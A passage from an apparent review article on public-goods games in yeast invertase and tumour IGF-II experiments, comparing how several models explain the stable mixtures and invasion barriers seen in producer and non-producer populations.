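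The experimenters could also favour non-producers by limiting histidine, an amino acid the producer strain could not make, which raised the cost of producing. Extra glucose favoured non-producers too, because the 1 per cent a producer keeps is worth less when sugar is plentiful. In *Games microbes play* (2010), a talk abstract, Gore adds that spatial structure always helped producers in this system, contrary to a theoretical prediction by Hauert and Doebeli. In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory* (2017), Zomorrodi and Segrè set out to reproduce the yeast equilibria from a model of the cells' metabolism. In their model, too, the outcome depends on the cost of invertase and the share of sugar that producers capture.

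### When a mixture grows best

In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) used two yeast strains that differed only in the invertase gene. To measure how much making the enzyme reduces fitness, they grew both strains on glucose without sucrose, where the enzyme is useless, and non-producers were 4 per cent fitter (15 replicates). To measure the enzyme's benefit, they grew each strain alone on sucrose. Producers grew at 0.56 doublings per hour and non-producers at 0.46 (four replicates each). Non-producers can grow alone on sucrose because yeast can also take it up directly, though inefficiently.

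They then spread mixtures with 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent producers on agar plates with sucrose. The relative fitness of producers fell as their starting share rose. From a fitted curve, with three replicates per point, the two types were estimated to be equally fit at about 38 per cent producers on well-mixed plates and 46 per cent on poorly mixed ones. Each plate ran only until the sugar was gone, so the experiment did not show whether a population would settle at these shares. It also cannot rule out a barrier to the spread of producers that start below 20 per cent.

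Surprisingly, plates with both types had the most cells after the sugar had run out (nine replicates per point). MacLean and colleagues explain this with a model of yeast metabolism. Many producers together release a burst of glucose, and yeast uses abundant glucose wastefully. Having some non-producers makes the burst smaller and longer. Producers also keep making invertase after the sucrose has gone, because they respond to glucose, not sucrose. The model also requires patchy mixing. As it predicts, the advantage of mixtures disappeared in shaken liquid cultures and at a very low sucrose concentration (0.01 per cent), but persisted at an intermediate concentration.

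MacLean and colleagues contrast this with the two-player snowdrift game, in which the benefit is b and two cooperators split the cost c. The mean payoff in that game, (2b − c)(x − x²/2), is highest when everyone cooperates, but this depends on the shared cost. In the volunteer's dilemma for pairs, where each producer bears the full cost, the best frequency of producers at c = 0.2 was 0.90. A mixture of producers and non-producers can therefore grow best without any special feature of yeast, although the shaken cultures suggest that a constant cost was not enough here.

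It is doubtful whether such mixtures exist outside the laboratory. MacLean and colleagues state that about 10 per cent of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced invertase.

### Archetti's objection to two-player models

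Game theory was first applied to cancer as a pairwise snowdrift game, and both groups of yeast researchers also called their system a snowdrift game. Archetti (2013), in *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*, objects that a diffusing molecule reaches every cell within its range, not just one partner, and that results for two players do not carry over to such collective interactions. In particular, a pairwise game has at most one interior rest point, so it cannot have both a stable mixture and a threshold frequency that rare producers must exceed to spread.

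For yeast, the objection is mainly about terminology. The model by Gore and colleagues lets each cell's growth depend on the whole population, and the gain from producing changes sign once, from + to −, as it does in a two-player snowdrift game. In such cases a pairwise game with suitable payoffs gives the right number of stable states, but it doesn't show how they depend on group size or the shape of the benefit. MacLean and colleagues consider two-player payoffs too inexact for their system, because costs and benefits both change with the frequency of producers. If the gains have the signs − + −, the pairwise game is wrong even qualitatively. The observation to look for is therefore whether rare producers can invade, and tumour cells differed from yeast in this respect.

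### Tumour cells that share IGF-II

Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, worked with cells from mouse insulinomas, which are pancreatic tumours. The producers made the growth factor IGF-II, while the non-producers came from mice that lacked the gene for it. To measure the benefit, they grew non-producers alone with increasing amounts of added IGF-II, and growth rose along a curve they describe as sigmoid. Producers hardly responded, presumably because they already made enough. At high concentrations, non-producers outgrew producers, which suggests a cost of production. They also outgrew producers in medium taken from producer cultures, as one would expect if the cells share the factor.

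The model, which combined a sigmoid benefit with random groups of cells, predicted a stable mixture of producers and non-producers and a barrier that keeps rare producers from spreading. It also predicted that both would disappear at a high enough ratio of cost to benefit. The experimenters varied this ratio by changing the amount of serum, a standard additive that contains IGF-II and other growth factors. Cells depend less on their neighbours when the serum supplies more of these factors.

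In 10 per cent serum, producers declined rapidly. At lower concentrations they increased, and at intermediate ones the two types coexisted, except in some cultures that started with few producers, where the producers died out. Producers and non-producers grown together for five days showed the same pattern. The share of producers fell if it was very low or very high at the start and rose if it was in between. More serum lowered the share at which producers stabilised and raised the starting share they needed to avoid dying out, until they could not persist at any starting share. Mixed cultures also grew fastest at intermediate shares of producers, as the model predicted.

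The experiment therefore found that the direction of change differed between the two sides of the mixture, which slow selection towards one type would not produce. Its precision is harder to judge, because the main text shows the quartiles across cultures but not the number of replicate cultures. Differences between cultures matter much more than the sampling error, which is about 0.2 percentage points because the experimenters typically counted 50,000 cells per sample. Only the producers carried the fluorescent marker used for counting, so any cost of the marker would be counted as a cost of producing IGF-II.

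The barrier rose with serum, which fits a higher ratio of cost to benefit but not a simple shift of the S-shaped benefit curve. Archetti and colleagues suggest that added IGF-II might reduce the number of producers the cells need, which would move the curve's inflection point h to the left. But a lower h reduces both rest points, as the examples with h = 0.7 and h = 0.3 showed, so the barrier should have fallen.

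### Other explanations of the same data

Archetti and colleagues compared their model with the data only qualitatively. Li and Thirumalai (2018), in *Share, but unequally*, fitted the measured growth of non-producers with a Hill function,

growth = 2.0 + 18.9 · C^0.7 / (3.2^0.7 + C^0.7),

where C is the concentration of IGF-II. This fitted much better than a logistic curve. An exponent of 0.7 means diminishing returns at every concentration, so the benefit curve that Archetti and colleagues call sigmoid may well be concave.

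A concave benefit shared equally within random groups cannot produce a barrier, because its gains change sign at most once. Li and Thirumalai obtain the barrier from unequal sharing. In their model, a producer receives IGF-II in proportion to 80x and a non-producer in proportion to 8x, plus whatever the serum supplies to both. If the cost of production lowers growth by 4.65, their equations give:

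| Serum | Barrier for producers | Stable share of producers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 6% | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| above about 7% | none | none |

As in the experiment, the barrier rises with serum although the cost stays constant. But the barrier comes from the questionable assumption that a producer's extra IGF-II approaches zero as x does, so that a lone producer bears the cost and gets nothing in return. Li and Thirumalai justify unequal sharing by slow diffusion or fast uptake, and in either case a lone producer should keep some of what it makes. If it kept enough to offset the cost, as a yeast cell does, rare producers could invade.

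Kimmel and colleagues fitted a sigmoid model to the same cultures. They let the group size vary between 4 and 40 because nobody had measured how many cells share the factor. At 5 per cent serum, they estimated the barrier at 0.235 and the mixture at 0.784, each about 0.1 higher than in Li and Thirumalai's model. Both models reproduce the main pattern, so the frequencies are not enough to tell which benefit curve is right.

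Ma and Durrett (2018), in *A simple evolutionary game*, use a model without a curved benefit. Producers reproduce at a constant rate of 1, which matches their weak response to added IGF-II. Non-producers reproduce at a rate of λ > 1 times the fraction of producers within reach. If the factor reaches all cells equally, the two types grow equally fast at x = 1/λ, which is 0.8 for λ = 1.25. This mixture is stable because non-producers grow more slowly when producers are rarer. However, the model has no barrier, so it does not explain why producers that started at a low frequency died out.

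| Model | Response to the good | What producers get for themselves | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore and colleagues, yeast | concave | 1 per cent of their sugar | no |
| Archetti and colleagues, IGF-II | sigmoid | one more producer in their group | yes |
| Li and Thirumalai, IGF-II | concave | a larger share of all IGF-II | yes |
| Ma and Durrett, IGF-II | linear for non-producers | full growth without others | no |

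Choosing between these models would require measuring how producers grow when they are rare and the medium contains little IGF-II. Li and Thirumalai point out that the original study did not systematically measure producers' growth.

### The dispute over growing cultures

In *Complexity and stability in growing cancer cell populations*, a letter to the journal that had published the experiment, Gerlee and Altrock (2015) accepted its central finding but had doubts about the theory. They agreed that the growth rates of both cell types depended on the frequency of producers and that serum had a similar effect, so IGF-II could be regarded as a public good. In a blog post of the same title, Gerlee (2015) called the experimental work beautiful but wrote that he and Altrock had concerns about how the article explained the data. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori replied in a letter, *Diffusion and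 population size in game theory models of cancer*.

The model keeps population size constant, while cells in a culture multiply. Li and Thirumalai later raised the same objection. But growth alone does not move the rest points, because total population size cancels from the replicator equation. It is also absent from Li and Thirumalai's equations for the frequencies. Archetti and colleagues had also reported simulations in which neither cell density nor the frequency of transfers to fresh medium made much difference.

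Diffusion is the weaker point, because each molecule can reach more cells as a culture fills up. Group size then increases during the experiment, which may shift the positions of the mixture and the barrier, so a culture's composition could keep changing even though the equilibrium at each moment is stable. The replicator equation also overstates the speed of change in many growing cultures, as Gerlee and Altrock showed in 2017. The change over five days is therefore better evidence of the direction of selection than of how long a mixture takes to form.

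### Later tests

Li and Thirumalai also applied their model to an earlier mouse experiment on glioblastoma, a brain tumour. One type of cell, the producers, secretes signalling molecules such as interleukin-6, which help the other type to grow. The experimenters injected mixtures with different shares of producers, and tumours that started with 90 per cent producers grew faster than tumours of producers only. Li and Thirumalai took the model's parameters from the growth curves for 0, 50 and 100 per cent producers, and the model correctly predicted the curves for 10 and 90 per cent. It also predicts that growth is fastest at 77 per cent producers and that a stable mixture forms from any start that includes both types. The growth curves cannot confirm that a stable mixture forms, because they show the volume of the tumours and not their composition.

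Private access has been studied more in microbes. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024) reports that producers spread in a microbial population when they kept more of the good for themselves. A larger ε has the same effect in the yeast model, where raising it from 1 to 2 per cent at c = 0.01 increases the stable share of producers from 10 to 24 per cent.

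*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) examines a different yeast and a different public good. Some cells form clusters that sink quickly, and single cells can attach to these clusters and sink with them without helping to form them. The single cells meet many clusters at high density and do well, but at low density they meet few and have trouble persisting, although they grow faster. The outcome therefore depends on density as well as the frequency of producers, and a benefit curve measured at one density may not apply at another.

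Experiments with people could in principle avoid the measurement problem, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows b(j) exactly. But most have used a linear benefit, as the review *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out. Those experiments cannot test whether groups settle at the mixture a curved benefit would produce.
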